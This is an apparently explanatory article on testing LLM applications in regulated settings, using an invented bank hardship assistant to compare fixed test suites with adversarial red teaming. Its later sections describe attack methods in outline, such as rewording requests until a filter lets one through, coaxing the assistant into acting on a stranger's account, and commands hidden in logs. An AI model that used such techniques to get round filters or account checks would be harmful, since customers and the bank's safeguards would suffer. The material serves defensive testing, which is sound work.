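# Testing LLM applications in regulated settings: fixed test suites and adversarial testing at task, system and scenario level

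## What an LLM application is and the ways it can be tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM application is a product built around such a model. It includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, its filters, the other programs it can operate (its "tools") and the screen the user sees. The bare model is the LLM without the other parts. Testing an LLM application means giving it inputs, observing what it does and judging whether that was acceptable. Banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations test an application before and after release, partly to find faults and partly to have results to show the regulator.

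In this invented example, a bank runs an assistant for customers in financial difficulty. The assistant answers from the bank's policy documents and can open a hardship case, which is a file containing a request for staff to ease the customer's repayments. Under the bank's policy, a customer who has lost their income may pause card payments for up to three months if a member of staff agrees.

### One question, from keyboard to reviewer

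A customer types, "I lost my job last week and can't make my card payment. What can you do?" The message passes through most of the parts that the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) lists as typical of an LLM application, and through a few others. The Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

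The input filter first screens what users type, masking card numbers and blocking abuse and obvious attacks. If it relies on a crude list of alarming words, it could also turn away a customer who writes that they are desperate. The application then adds the system instructions, which the bank wrote and which go to the model with every message. They tell the model to answer only from bank policy, give no advice on debts to other lenders, and offer to open a case when someone reports lost income. Retrieval then searches the policy documents for passages close to the question and adds them to what the model will read. If the search returns last year's policy, the model may accurately describe a six-month pause that the bank no longer offers.

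The model receives all of this as one long text and writes a reply. Before the customer sees it, the output filter checks the reply for problems such as another customer's details or a promise to cancel the debt. If the customer wants a case, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request with the action, the account and the reason, and ordinary code carries it out. IMDA notes that an output filter may also check these calls before they run. The screen shows the reply, perhaps with a notice that a person will make the decision, which a worried customer may not read. Finally, a human reviewer employed by the bank opens the case and grants or refuses the pause.

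An LLM application can give the right final answer even when one of its parts has failed. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly although its search retrieved irrelevant documents. The same fault may produce a wrong answer for the next customer. The guidelines therefore pair tests of the finished output with component tests, which examine one part alone or switch it off to show what changes.

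### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

An ordinary software test runs a program on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. The result should stay the same unless the code changes. Much of the bank assistant can still be tested this way. For example, a test can check whether the code that opens a case writes the right account number into the file. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that conventional tests apply directly to the code around the model, need to be reinterpreted for the part that assembles prompts, and need to be replaced by statistical evaluation for the model itself. They add that many faults arise between these parts. For example, a formatting error in the outer code can garble the prompt and lead the model to produce a bad answer, and testing the model alone would not reveal the cause.

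One problem in testing the model itself is that the same input can produce different outputs. A language model builds its reply one fragment of a word at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely fragment and so repeat its output, but in practice it often doesn't. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran finance tasks on five models, sixteen times under each condition, and counted how often the outputs matched character for character. At temperature zero, two small models (7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters matched in 12.5% of runs (two of sixteen; 95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%).

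Khatchadourian and Franco take this as a reason to prefer small models for regulated work. Five models seem too few to show that size is the cause, and they cite work that attributes most of the variation to how servers process requests in batches. Their measure is also strict, counting a reply with "can" in place of "may" as a mismatch, and it does not test correctness, since a model can give the same wrong reply all sixteen times. The temperature setting is also not always available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its *Migration guide* that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs", and the October 2026 version of its programming interface rejects the setting.

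So passing a test once is weak evidence. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each, and for some prompts the reply met every requirement in one run and failed in another. Applications that take actions can vary in more ways than those that only produce text. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, which calls traditional software testing "insufficient" for such systems, lists the choice of tool and the handover from one agent to another among the places where variation enters. An agent is an application in which the model picks its own next steps. The bank assistant might open a case in one run and only explain how to ask for one in the next.

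A second difficulty is that many different answers are acceptable. Software testers call whatever decides between pass and fail the test oracle, and for a fixed calculation the oracle is simply the right number. For agents, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued": the same query can have several good answers, and which of them is acceptable may depend on who is asking. Consider three replies to the customer above:

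- "You may be able to pause payments for up to three months."
- "A pause is possible. Three months is the limit, and a colleague has to approve it."
- "We will pause your payments for three months."

The first two replies are fine. The third is worded much like the first but is wrong, because only staff can grant a pause. An exact-match test would fail good answers, and a test based on similar wording would pass the third reply. Testers therefore write conditions, here that the reply must give the three-month limit and must not promise the pause. Alternatively, they have the reply graded by a person or by an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another system's output.

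Testers can also work without an answer key. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in IEEE's *Computer* magazine, recommends metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how the outputs of two or more runs should relate. For example, the offer should stay the same if the customer writes "I was made redundant" instead of "I lost my job". This check can miss an error that appears in both answers.

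When a bank rents its model over the internet, the supplier controls when the model changes. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it told customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model would retire on 30 November, after which requests to it would fail. That leaves about two months to test a replacement, which will not behave in the same way. Claude Opus 5, for example, writes longer replies by default than Opus 4.8 did, and instructions to double-check its work, which were useful with earlier models, now make it check too much.

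A model that is better overall can still be worse on particular cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of four model families with the same prompts. The models had to grade how well a passage answers a search query, which is closer to the bank's retrieval step than to a conversation with a customer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1, yet it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. Whether an update is an improvement also depends on the application around the model, including its prompt. The move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement on one test collection from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another.

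Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

P(new version wrong | old version right),

the share of newly wrong cases among those that used to be right. Suppose the bank has 1,000 test questions, the old model answers 900 correctly and the new one 930. With a negative flip rate of 5.7%, about 51 questions that used to get a right answer now get a wrong one, and the overall score has still gone up by 30. On one set of programming problems in Sheng and Lu's experiments, the old versions had between 121 and 296 correct solutions, depending on the model pair, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. These were small open models, and the large hosted models a bank might rent could well flip less often.

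Some changes come without notice. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suspect a silent change on the supplier's side. With so few runs, ordinary variation would explain the failure just as well. They also cite a firmer case from August 2025, when, by Anthropic's own account, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to the same model without any change to the interface. The bank can also cause such changes itself. Zhou (2026) observes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that new documents in the search collection can alter behaviour even when no developer has changed any code. When the policy team uploads a revised hardship policy, it therefore creates a new version of the assistant.

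### Three levels and two modes

Tests differ in how much of the application they cover. A task-level test checks one input or one component against a defined correct behaviour. A system-level test checks the assembled application from user input to final output. Microsoft advises agent developers to validate this whole flow, including retrieval and tool calls. A scenario-level test checks a whole course of events in which a user pursues a goal over several turns in a particular setting.

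Tests also differ in whether their inputs depend on the application's earlier responses. A static test suite is a set of cases that the tester fixes in advance and reruns unchanged, such as a golden set of questions with expert-approved answers. In dynamic adversarial testing, a person or program chooses each new input based on earlier responses, to find failures. Red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for failures, usually works this way.

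Level and mode are independent of each other. The bank could run a test in every combination:

| Level | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Send 50 fixed questions to the retrieval step and check that each returns the current policy passage. | Reword one forbidden request again and again, guided by what the input filter blocks, until a version gets through. |
| System | Send 200 fixed questions through the whole assistant and check each reply for the three-month limit and for promises it must not make. | Try to make the whole assistant open a case on a stranger's account, revising the message after each refusal and starting a new session each time. |
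| Scenario | Play a script of eight customer messages, from job loss to request for help, and check that the right case exists at the end. | Let a simulated user, a program in the role of a distressed customer, choose each message after reading the last reply and press for a promise to cancel the debt. |

IMDA treats testing conversations of several turns as a job for red teaming, because fixed benchmarks suit them poorly. A fixed script can fail to follow the conversation. For example, if the assistant asks for the customer's income at the second turn and the script moves on to a question about fees, the rest of the test examines a conversation that no real person would have. But a script is still useful because the bank can run it before and after an update and compare the results.

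No standard sets the names of the levels, and the division into task, system and scenario is this reference's own. Ma and colleagues divide the application into a system shell, a layer that assembles prompts, and the model. Zhou's three layers are guardrails, prompt assembly with retrieval, and a "system and user experience" layer that includes the screen and the logs. A supplier's report of "system testing" may therefore describe a check of the outer code, the interface or the whole product, so it helps to ask the supplier which.

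### What a regulated setting adds

A supervised company must be able to show people who were not involved in developing its assistant that the assistant works, under rules that vary by country and sector. The bank cannot rely on a developer's impression that the hardship assistant works. It needs test results that it can tie to a particular model, set of instructions and collection of documents, and a named person who answers for the decision to release. Zhou recommends explicitly assigning responsibility for designing, running and reviewing tests, having the developers' conclusions independently challenged, and fixing in advance which results block a release.

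Inspectors may also want to look at individual cases long after the event. Khatchadourian and Franco read this as a demand for reproducible outputs, so that the same customer profile yields the same decision months or years later. Zhou asks for audit records with enough detail about prompts, model versions and outputs to support an investigation, which are easier to supply. If the model has been retired, nobody can rerun the conversation, but a complete log still shows what the assistant told the customer.

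The people at risk also did not choose the system. The customer who lost a job chose the bank, but had no say in its decision to put an assistant between customers and its hardship team. A wrong answer may lead to a missed payment and a mark on that customer's credit record when they are already short of money. A good average score is not enough if the failures fall mainly on customers like this one.

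Testing effort is limited, and there are four views on where it should go: fixed suites that anyone can rerun and inspect, adversarial testing that looks for failures nobody listed, tests of the whole application instead of the model alone, or realistic scenarios with real users. People who hold these views disagree about whether a good score on fixed tests predicts behaviour under pressure, whether fairness tests find the bias that matters in use, how many tests are enough, and how far the scores can be trusted.

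## The case for fixed test suites

Supporters of fixed suites argue mainly that a supervised firm can put the results to practical use. Because the cases are fixed, a second team can repeat the test and should get a similar score. If the score differs by more than chance would explain, something in the application has changed.

Suppose the bank's hardship policy has a clause requiring staff to approve every payment pause. A tester writes six cases for that clause and labels each with the clause number. When a new model arrives, the bank runs all six on the old and new versions and compares the replies. If managers agreed beforehand to block a release if the assistant promises even one pause, they don't have to debate the decision just before launch. When an inspector asks a year later how the bank checked the clause, the compliance team can produce the cases, the replies, the scores and the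 date. A skilled tester who spends an afternoon trying to trick the assistant may well find a worse fault, but the bank will have less evidence to compare between versions or show an inspector.

Standards bodies have begun to write guidance for tests of this kind. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a draft guide that aims to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and acknowledges that consistent practices for this "are only beginning to emerge". The guide covers language models, so a bank would have to adapt it to test a whole application.

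Sorting such tests by type goes back to CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020. To learn more about a program than its average accuracy, they borrowed from software engineering and defined three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one simple ability, such as understanding "not". An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test changes something that should matter and checks that the output moves the right way. For example, the bank assistant should not give a less helpful answer when a customer adds "my partner has lost their job too". Most of the suites below use versions of the first two types.

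### How testers build and score each suite

**Unit tests** cover the parts around the model, mostly with ordinary code. For example, a test of the prompt builder passes in a question and two policy passages, then checks that the finished prompt includes the system instructions and both passages, and that it contains nothing from another customer's file.

To test a filter, the tester needs messages that it should block and messages that it should let through, and counts both kinds of mistake. When a filter misses a message it should have blocked, IMDA recommends checking the score it gave that message. The filter may not have detected the problem at all, in which case the bank needs another filter or more rules. Or it may have detected the problem but scored the message just under the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold fixes that, but risks blocking more messages from customers who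 write that they are desperate.

To test retrieval, an expert marks the passages that the search should find for each question. Recall is the share of the marked passages that the search finds, and precision is the share of the passages it finds that were marked. If the job-loss question needs two passages, one on the three-month limit and one on staff approval, and the search returns five passages that include the first but not the second, recall is one half and precision is one fifth. IMDA suggests working on recall first, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages but can't make up for a missing one. Without the passage on staff approval, the assistant could easily promise the pause.

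**Golden sets** test the finished answer. Experts write representative questions and list the facts that a good reply needs, and the test checks for those facts however they are worded. Zhou lists three kinds of condition: specific values, the absence of contradictions, and mandatory elements. Here is a complete invented case for the bank assistant.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | HARD-014, version 3 |
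| Requirement | Hardship policy, clause on payment pauses |
| Set-up | Test customer with one credit card and no open case; current policy in the search collection |
| Customer's message | "I lost my job last week and can't make my card payment. What can you do?" |
| The reply must | Give three months as the longest pause; present the pause as possible, not certain; offer to open a hardship case |
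| The reply must not | Promise a pause or a cancelled debt; mention last year's six-month pause; advise on debts to other lenders |
| Behind the reply | Retrieval returns the current passage on pauses; no case opens before the customer agrees |
| Pass rule | Every condition holds in each of five runs. A promised pause in any run blocks the release. |
| Owner | The head of the hardship team, who reviews the case whenever the policy changes |

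Simple code can check most of this by searching the reply for the three-month limit, comparing the identifier of the retrieved passage and checking the log for tool calls. Whether a reply promises a pause depends on its meaning, so the bank would use an LLM judge for that and have a person read a sample of the verdicts. "You may be able to pause payments for up to three months" meets the first two conditions, and the reply passes if the assistant also offers a case. Five runs are still few, because an assistant that promises a pause in one run out of ten would make no such promise in all five 59% of the time.

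Longer answers need finer scoring. IMDA recommends splitting the reply into single claims, by hand or with an LLM, and computing two scores:

precision = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the reply

completeness = accurate claims in the reply / claims in the expected answer

If a reply makes five claims, four of them accurate, and the expected answer has six, precision is 80% and completeness is 67%. An accurate but irrelevant remark, such as one about branch opening hours, would raise the completeness score, so the tester should count only claims that match an expected one.

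The Starter Kit also describes how the testing firm Resaro examined an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts for investigators at financial institutions. The test suite had 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as missing values and inconsistent figures. Resaro used LLMs to extract the stated facts from each summary, then compared amounts, dates and names with the known ones.

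**Policy suites** contain prompts that the application should refuse or redirect. For the bank, one might be "Should I stop paying my other card first?" If the assistant has a single fixed refusal sentence, the tester can score replies by exact match. If the wording varies, the tester needs an LLM judge or a search for typical refusal phrases. The phrase search takes little compute but can easily count advice as a refusal, since a reply can begin "I'm sorry, I can't advise on that" and then advise.

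An assistant that refuses everything would get full marks on such a suite, so testers pair it with legitimate questions that look suspicious. IMDA recommends the public benchmark XSTest for this, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A bank would want its own prompts, such as "These card payments are killing me, can I pause them?" IMDA warns that an application with a narrow remit may rightly refuse many of the public benchmark's safe prompts and so look overcautious.

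In **leakage tests**, the tester adds invented customers, with names and account numbers in realistic formats, to the test data and the search collection, then sends prompts that try to extract their details. A reply fails if it contains one of the invented numbers where it doesn't belong. This puts no real customer at risk, and a plain text search is enough to check the result. IMDA suggests that most of the prompts should ask for a particular person's data, with a few vague ones such as "give me a credit card number". It also recommends counting replies in which the application tries to comply but gets the number wrong. Such a reply leaks nothing, but it shows that the application did not refuse the request. IMDA advises planting the invented records sparingly, because they can change how the application behaves.

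**Robustness suites** take questions the assistant already answers well and reword or misspell them. "i lost my jobb last wk cant pay card" should lead to the same facts as the original question, so testers can reuse the golden case's pass rule. The key measure is the difference in scores between the two versions. Counterfactual pairs use the same technique to look for bias, changing only an attribute such as the customer's sex. Ma and colleagues propose choosing variants to cover different task types, language styles and levels of complexity, rather than paths through the code as in software testing. Ten kinds of request in four styles and at three levels would give the bank 120 combinations, and it could easily see which had no tests.

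**Regression suites** combine cases from the other suites. Zhou proposes a compact, frozen set of the most valuable factual, policy, privacy and bias cases, plus every important failure seen so far. The bank would run it automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. It would compare the results with the previous version's using the original pass rules, so a reply could be worded quite differently and still pass.

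### From a risk to a test, and from a test to a decision

Having many suites doesn't show that the bank has thought of everything important. Zhou's January 2026 framework therefore starts from risks and assigns tests to each. It covers six risk categories across Zhou's three layers of an application: guardrails, prompt assembly and system. The example failures come from an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform.

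| Risk | Example failure | Main tests | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Mixes old and current procedures | Golden sets, retrieval checks | Prompt assembly and retrieval; system |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Comments on clinical matters instead of the product | Policy suites, refusal checks | Guardrails; system |
| Privacy and security | Repeats planted identifiers | Leakage tests, hidden-instruction tests, log checks | All three |
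| Bias and unfairness | Gives large academic centres fuller guidance than small community sites | Paired prompts, comparison of groups | Prompt assembly; system |
| Instability under change | Refuses less reliably after a model swap | Frozen regression suite, monitoring | Prompt assembly; system |
| Adversarial misuse | Follows commands hidden in logs | Red teaming, replay of earlier attacks | All three |

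A reviewer can use the table to find which test covers a given risk, or to judge whether a given test is needed. The table also roughly shows what work people still have to do. Zhou rates automation as highly promising for checking planted identifiers and required facts, but wants experts to interpret differences between groups.

The framework rests on one illustrative case, and Zhou gives no results from running its tests. Zhou acknowledges that the framework sets no metrics or thresholds and that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations or uses. It is a sensible way to organise a test plan, but there is no evidence yet that firms which follow it have fewer incidents or an easier time with their regulators.

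The IMDA guidelines are more useful for the missing thresholds. They advise setting each pass mark before the test, so that the score doesn't influence it. A team may adjust a mark afterwards if it has evidence and writes down the reason. Some marks are what IMDA calls hard gates, such as zero known failures on illegal content or self-harm. Others are set relative to the previous version, the bare model or the staff who did the work before. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default mark of 95% safe replies, but one seriously misleading answer to a citizen triggers an investigation whatever the overall score. The bank could accept 95% on tone and allow no promised pauses.

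### Why rerun the suite after every change

A small change to a prompt's wording can do more damage than its author expects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), first circulated in January as *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, tested the sort of advice that many developers paste into prompts to improve answers. It ran two small open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), through three suites of 30 cases. The first suite asked for data in JSON, a strict format that other programs read. The second asked for answers from supplied documents, with citations. The third asked the model to follow instructions on format and on when to refuse.

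Commey compared a simple baseline with four altered prompts. Adding a short wrapper about following instructions made almost no difference. The other three changes were generic rules after the user's request, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written to avoid conflicting with the task. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

| Suite and model | Baseline | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
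|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data in JSON, Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Data in JSON, Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers from documents, Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers from documents, Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen's score rose from 4 to 22 on JSON output but fell from 26 to 9 on answers from documents. A developer who tested only the JSON output would have seen an improvement and released the change. The same rules raised Llama's score on the document questions from 19 to 22, so one model's results would have been a poor predictor of the other's.

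The evidence is narrow. Commey ran each case once, wrote the prompts and the tests alone, and filled out the suites from templates. The document checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so they could not show that the sources supported an answer. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (70% to 95%, and 17% to 48%) are far apart.

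The report's appendix includes an earlier version of the experiment, in which Llama 3 passed all 20 JSON cases with the baseline prompt but only 90% with the improved one. In the later version, which starts from the same hand-written cases, the baseline passed none. The later tests fail any reply with text outside the JSON, which may explain the reversal. If so, the stricter pass rule alone determined whether the improved prompt raised or lowered the score. The rule therefore belongs under version control with the cases, or the bank may compare two scores that measure different things.

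The larger changes come from the supplier. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source applications coped when a provider withdrew the model they used. In a hand-checked sample of 180 migrations, 14 involved a silent failure, in which the application hid the error and kept running. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A nightly test on one fixed photograph of another breed would have caught this failure.

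Moving to a new model also means testing more than one prompt. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a typical business application in which each question goes through a safety check, intent classification, search query rewriting, answer generation and formatting. Each step has its own prompt, and a new model may respond differently to any of them. The report recommends treating the move as a release in its own right. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the routine used by the software company Tursio. Its developers run a small test bed on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes. They then run the larger regression suite, and if new failures appear, they add cases to the test bed and start again. Tursio says a migration now takes a couple of weeks instead of a couple of months.

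If the new version fails, going back to the old one may also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A bank that has already adjusted to the new version should also run the suite before returning to the old one.

One failed case may be chance, and a total can hide a real loss, so Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, divide the suite into slices of related cases and compare versions slice by slice. The bank's total, for example, could rise from 184 to 186 out of 200 while the slice on reduced working hours fell from 14 to 8 out of 15. Comparing slices would show that customers on short hours were getting more wrong answers. Muse and colleagues tried their method only on software repair, but the idea of slices carries over easily to other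 applications. Chishti and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small trial across versions of Claude, where code for databases and logins stayed stable while tasks with structured JSON drifted.

The choice of pass rule also matters. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran every test item 50 times per model version and checked whether differences were larger than chance would produce. On a test of instruction-following, the latest version did 3.9 percentage points worse under strict scoring but only 0.04 points worse under loose scoring, so almost the entire loss was in exact compliance with the required output. The code that reads a tool call might reject an extra opening sentence that a customer would hardly notice. The bank therefore needs the strict rule for tool calls but can use a looser one for replies on the screen.

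### How many cases to write

IMDA gives minimum sizes as good practice, 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but says there is no "magic number". Payment pauses alone would count as narrow, and the whole hardship service as wide. Higher risk calls for more unusual cases. Commey gives similar figures, with golden sets of 50 to 200 cases that a team can run after every change, and about 100 as a practical minimum for an early application.

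Sets of this size will catch a collapse like Qwen's, or a single reply that should never occur, but they are too small to detect a slow decline. Commey estimates that a team needs 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference reliably. The standard formula gives roughly that number when pass rates are in the low nineties, and more than 1,500 when they are near 50%, so a weaker application needs a larger suite. A confidence interval beside each pass rate would keep readers from overinterpreting small changes.

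Experts' time is usually the main constraint on building a fixed test suite. Zhou suggests using it first on answers with serious consequences, and planning each session so that it produces several lasting test cases. Software can draft further questions from the policy documents for an expert to correct, which is quicker than writing them from scratch. However, these questions tend to sound like the policy rather than like a customer who has just lost their job. Old support messages, with personal details removed, are a better source for the wording.

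### Objections and replies

Fixed suites go out of date as customers start asking about things nobody expected a year ago and attackers abandon tricks that no longer work. Zhou, whose framework relies heavily on fixed suites, accepts that they tend to become stale. Golden answers also become outdated. For example, if the bank shortens the pause to two months, case HARD-014 will fail every correct reply.

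The usual remedy is to maintain the suite. Each case has an owner and a link to the policy version behind it, so the team can find the cases to revise when a policy changes. When the live assistant gets something wrong, the team adds that case and a few similar ones, and it can do the same with failures found by red teaming. Commey recommends recording whether each case is synthetic, sampled from real use or derived from a failure. This maintenance mostly answers the objection for faults that somebody has noticed, but the first customer to run into a new fault will still do so before the suite tests for it.

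A second problem is that teams tune to the test. A developer who adjusts the prompt until all 100 cases pass may have fixed only those 100 replies. With public benchmarks, the model may also have seen the questions during training. Supporters of fixed suites respond by proposing held-out cases, which the developers never see and nobody uses to improve the prompt. The bank's independent validation team could keep 50 of them. If the assistant passes 97% of the developers' cases but only 80% of the hidden ones, tuning is a likely reason. The hidden cases become less useful each time they are run, because the developers will want to know what failed, so the validation team has to replace some from time to time.

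NIST applies the same idea to models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the institute's new programme tests models on blind data they have not had access to before, starting with models that handle both images and text.

Replacing cases means that a score on the new questions can't be compared directly with last year's. One way round this is to keep a frozen core for comparison and rotate the rest. When the rotating part changes, the bank can run the old and new cases on the same version of the assistant to measure how much of any difference comes from the questions. This makes the suite slower and more expensive to maintain, so small firms may reasonably settle for the core and a short hidden set.

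The objection about long conversations is harder to answer. Most fixed cases have one question and one reply, but a distressed customer may write ten messages, and the assistant's eighth reply may omit a condition that its second reply stated correctly. A fixed suite can partly test for this. Commey recommends cases that contain the conversation so far and the behaviour expected at each turn. The tester could freeze the first seven messages and the replies to them, then check only the answer to the eighth. Every run then has the same conversation history, because the assistant's earlier replies are part of the input.

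But those earlier replies came from an older version or from the tester's imagination. The current assistant might never have written them, and the test misses any mistakes it would make in the first seven turns. The tester also has to guess in advance which conversations will go wrong. IMDA describes benchmarks as good for "known knowns", the risks that a team can foresee, and recommends more dynamic testing where rare failures would be serious. Most supporters of fixed suites would accept this division. They argue that a bank should first test for the failures it already knows about, since those are the hardest to excuse when they happen again.

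## The case for adversarial testing

A bank that tests for every failure it knows about can still run into one that nobody expected. A fixed suite covers only the cases someone imagined, and real customers and fraudsters don't keep to those. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) call public safety benchmarks essential but "necessarily finite".

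Users also adapt to the assistant's replies. A fraudster whose request is refused will try another approach, and honest customers do much the same. Someone who asks for a six-month pause and learns that the limit is three may reply that their sister got six, ask about exceptions, and come back the next evening with a fuller account of their troubles. An adversarial tester can respond to the assistant's replies in this way, which a fixed test case cannot do. Because a fraudster can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, a 98% pass rate on 200 fixed questions gives little assurance against fraud.

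Writing more fixed cases helps less than one might hope when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in a serious failure. The chance that a random sample of n conversations includes at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n,

which is 63% for 10,000 conversations. To reach 99.99%, the bank would need about 92,000. IMDA gives the figure as roughly 10,000, which is too low, though the correction only strengthens its argument that brute force is impractical. Meanwhile, an assistant that handles 5,000 conversations a day would fail a customer about every other day. Adversarial testers don't sample at random. They look where failures seem likely and follow up anything odd.

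### How a campaign runs

The bank first decides whether the campaign is targeted or open-ended. In a targeted campaign, testers get a list of harms with examples and try to produce them, which covers the known risk areas systematically. In an open-ended campaign, they test the application however they choose and may find a harm that the list left out. IMDA also distinguishes content red teaming, which tests what the application writes, from cybersecurity red teaming, which tests the whole technical system. The hardship assistant needs some of both because it can open cases as well as discuss them.

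The testers then need a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking whether an attacker can only type messages or can also influence what the tools return or the application stores in memory. At the bank, a visitor to the public website can only type, a logged-in customer might upload a letter from an employer, and an employee can edit the policy documents. Without a threat model, testers may spend days on an attack that requires access no outsider has.

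Different testers find different faults. A debt adviser will notice a fluent answer that leaves out something a person in arrears needs to know. A security specialist is better at getting past filters, and someone who has missed payments knows how people write when they are frightened about money. IMDA recommends technical testers for adversarial work, subject experts for targeted campaigns and a mixture for open-ended campaigns. Testers' professional training also affects their approach. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), testers trained in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, treated the work as exploration, while those from language processing related it to familiar classification tasks. Some of the material is distressing, so IMDA advises limiting testers' exposure and giving them support.

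A campaign also needs a budget, in attempts or hours. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran a pilot in which outside firms tested 17 working applications by various methods. Most firms used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of combined effort over two to four weeks. The final report should state the budget, because five failures in 50 attempts is a much higher failure rate than five in 50,000.

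Before testing starts, the bank and the testers agree on what counts as a failure. A criterion such as "The assistant states or implies that the bank will pause payments without staff approval" is clear enough for two people to apply in the same way, whereas "The assistant is misleading" is too vague. IMDA prefers simple scoring because people apply fine-grained scales inconsistently. It lists three common measures: the share of acceptable replies, the share of refusals, and the number of turns before an unsafe reply.

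Triage, the sorting of finds by urgency, begins with repeating each one. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), where participants tried to extract protected data from simulated applications, the same input failed in one attempt and succeeded in another. A tester might therefore run each find ten times and record how often it works, then rank it by the harm it could do and the effort it takes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also advises recording tool calls and changes to memory, because the final reply can hide the failure. For example, an assistant might open a case on a stranger's account and then decline the request in its reply.

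Some repairs are more reliable than others. If the assistant opens cases on the wrong accounts, the bank could add a sentence to the system instructions, but ordinary code that checks whether the account belongs to the logged-in customer is much harder to bypass. In the retest, the testers repeat the original attempt and then look for a way around the repair, since it may block only the wording they reported. They should also rerun legitimate questions in case the repair now blocks them.

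### Letting a program do the attacking

Human red teaming is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly automate part of it. In the usual design, an attacking language model sends a message, the application replies, and an LLM judge scores the reply against the definition of failure. The attacking model then revises its message based on the reply and the score, and the cycle repeats until the attack succeeds or uses up its budget.

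*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Microsoft Research, adds a second decision to this loop, the choice of which risk to test next. The program averages the risk scores of all attempts so far in each category. Each score combines the failure's severity, how widely the harm could spread, how reliably the failure recurs and how confident the judge is. After a first pass over every category, the program makes more attempts in those with higher average scores. It balances this with Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. A category with few attempts has a wide range, so it still gets tested occasionally.

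Suppose the bank can run 300 attempts across three risks: promised pauses, leaked customer details and advice on other lenders' debts. After 20 attempts on each, the assistant has promised a pause six times and failed once on each of the others. Most of the remaining 240 attempts would go to promised pauses, but some would still go to leaks and debt advice in case the early results were misleading.

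A loop like this can easily find one weakness and then repeat it in slightly different words. Zhang and colleagues make the program vary the setting, language and format of its attempts, and they record which case each attempt came from. Wei and colleagues also require variety, as well as coverage of every risk category. On GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, Wei and colleagues' program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. This is an impressive result because the equal budget removes a program's usual advantage of volume. But it comes from one model, and several of the categories, such as deceptive alignment, are not close to a bank's everyday concerns.

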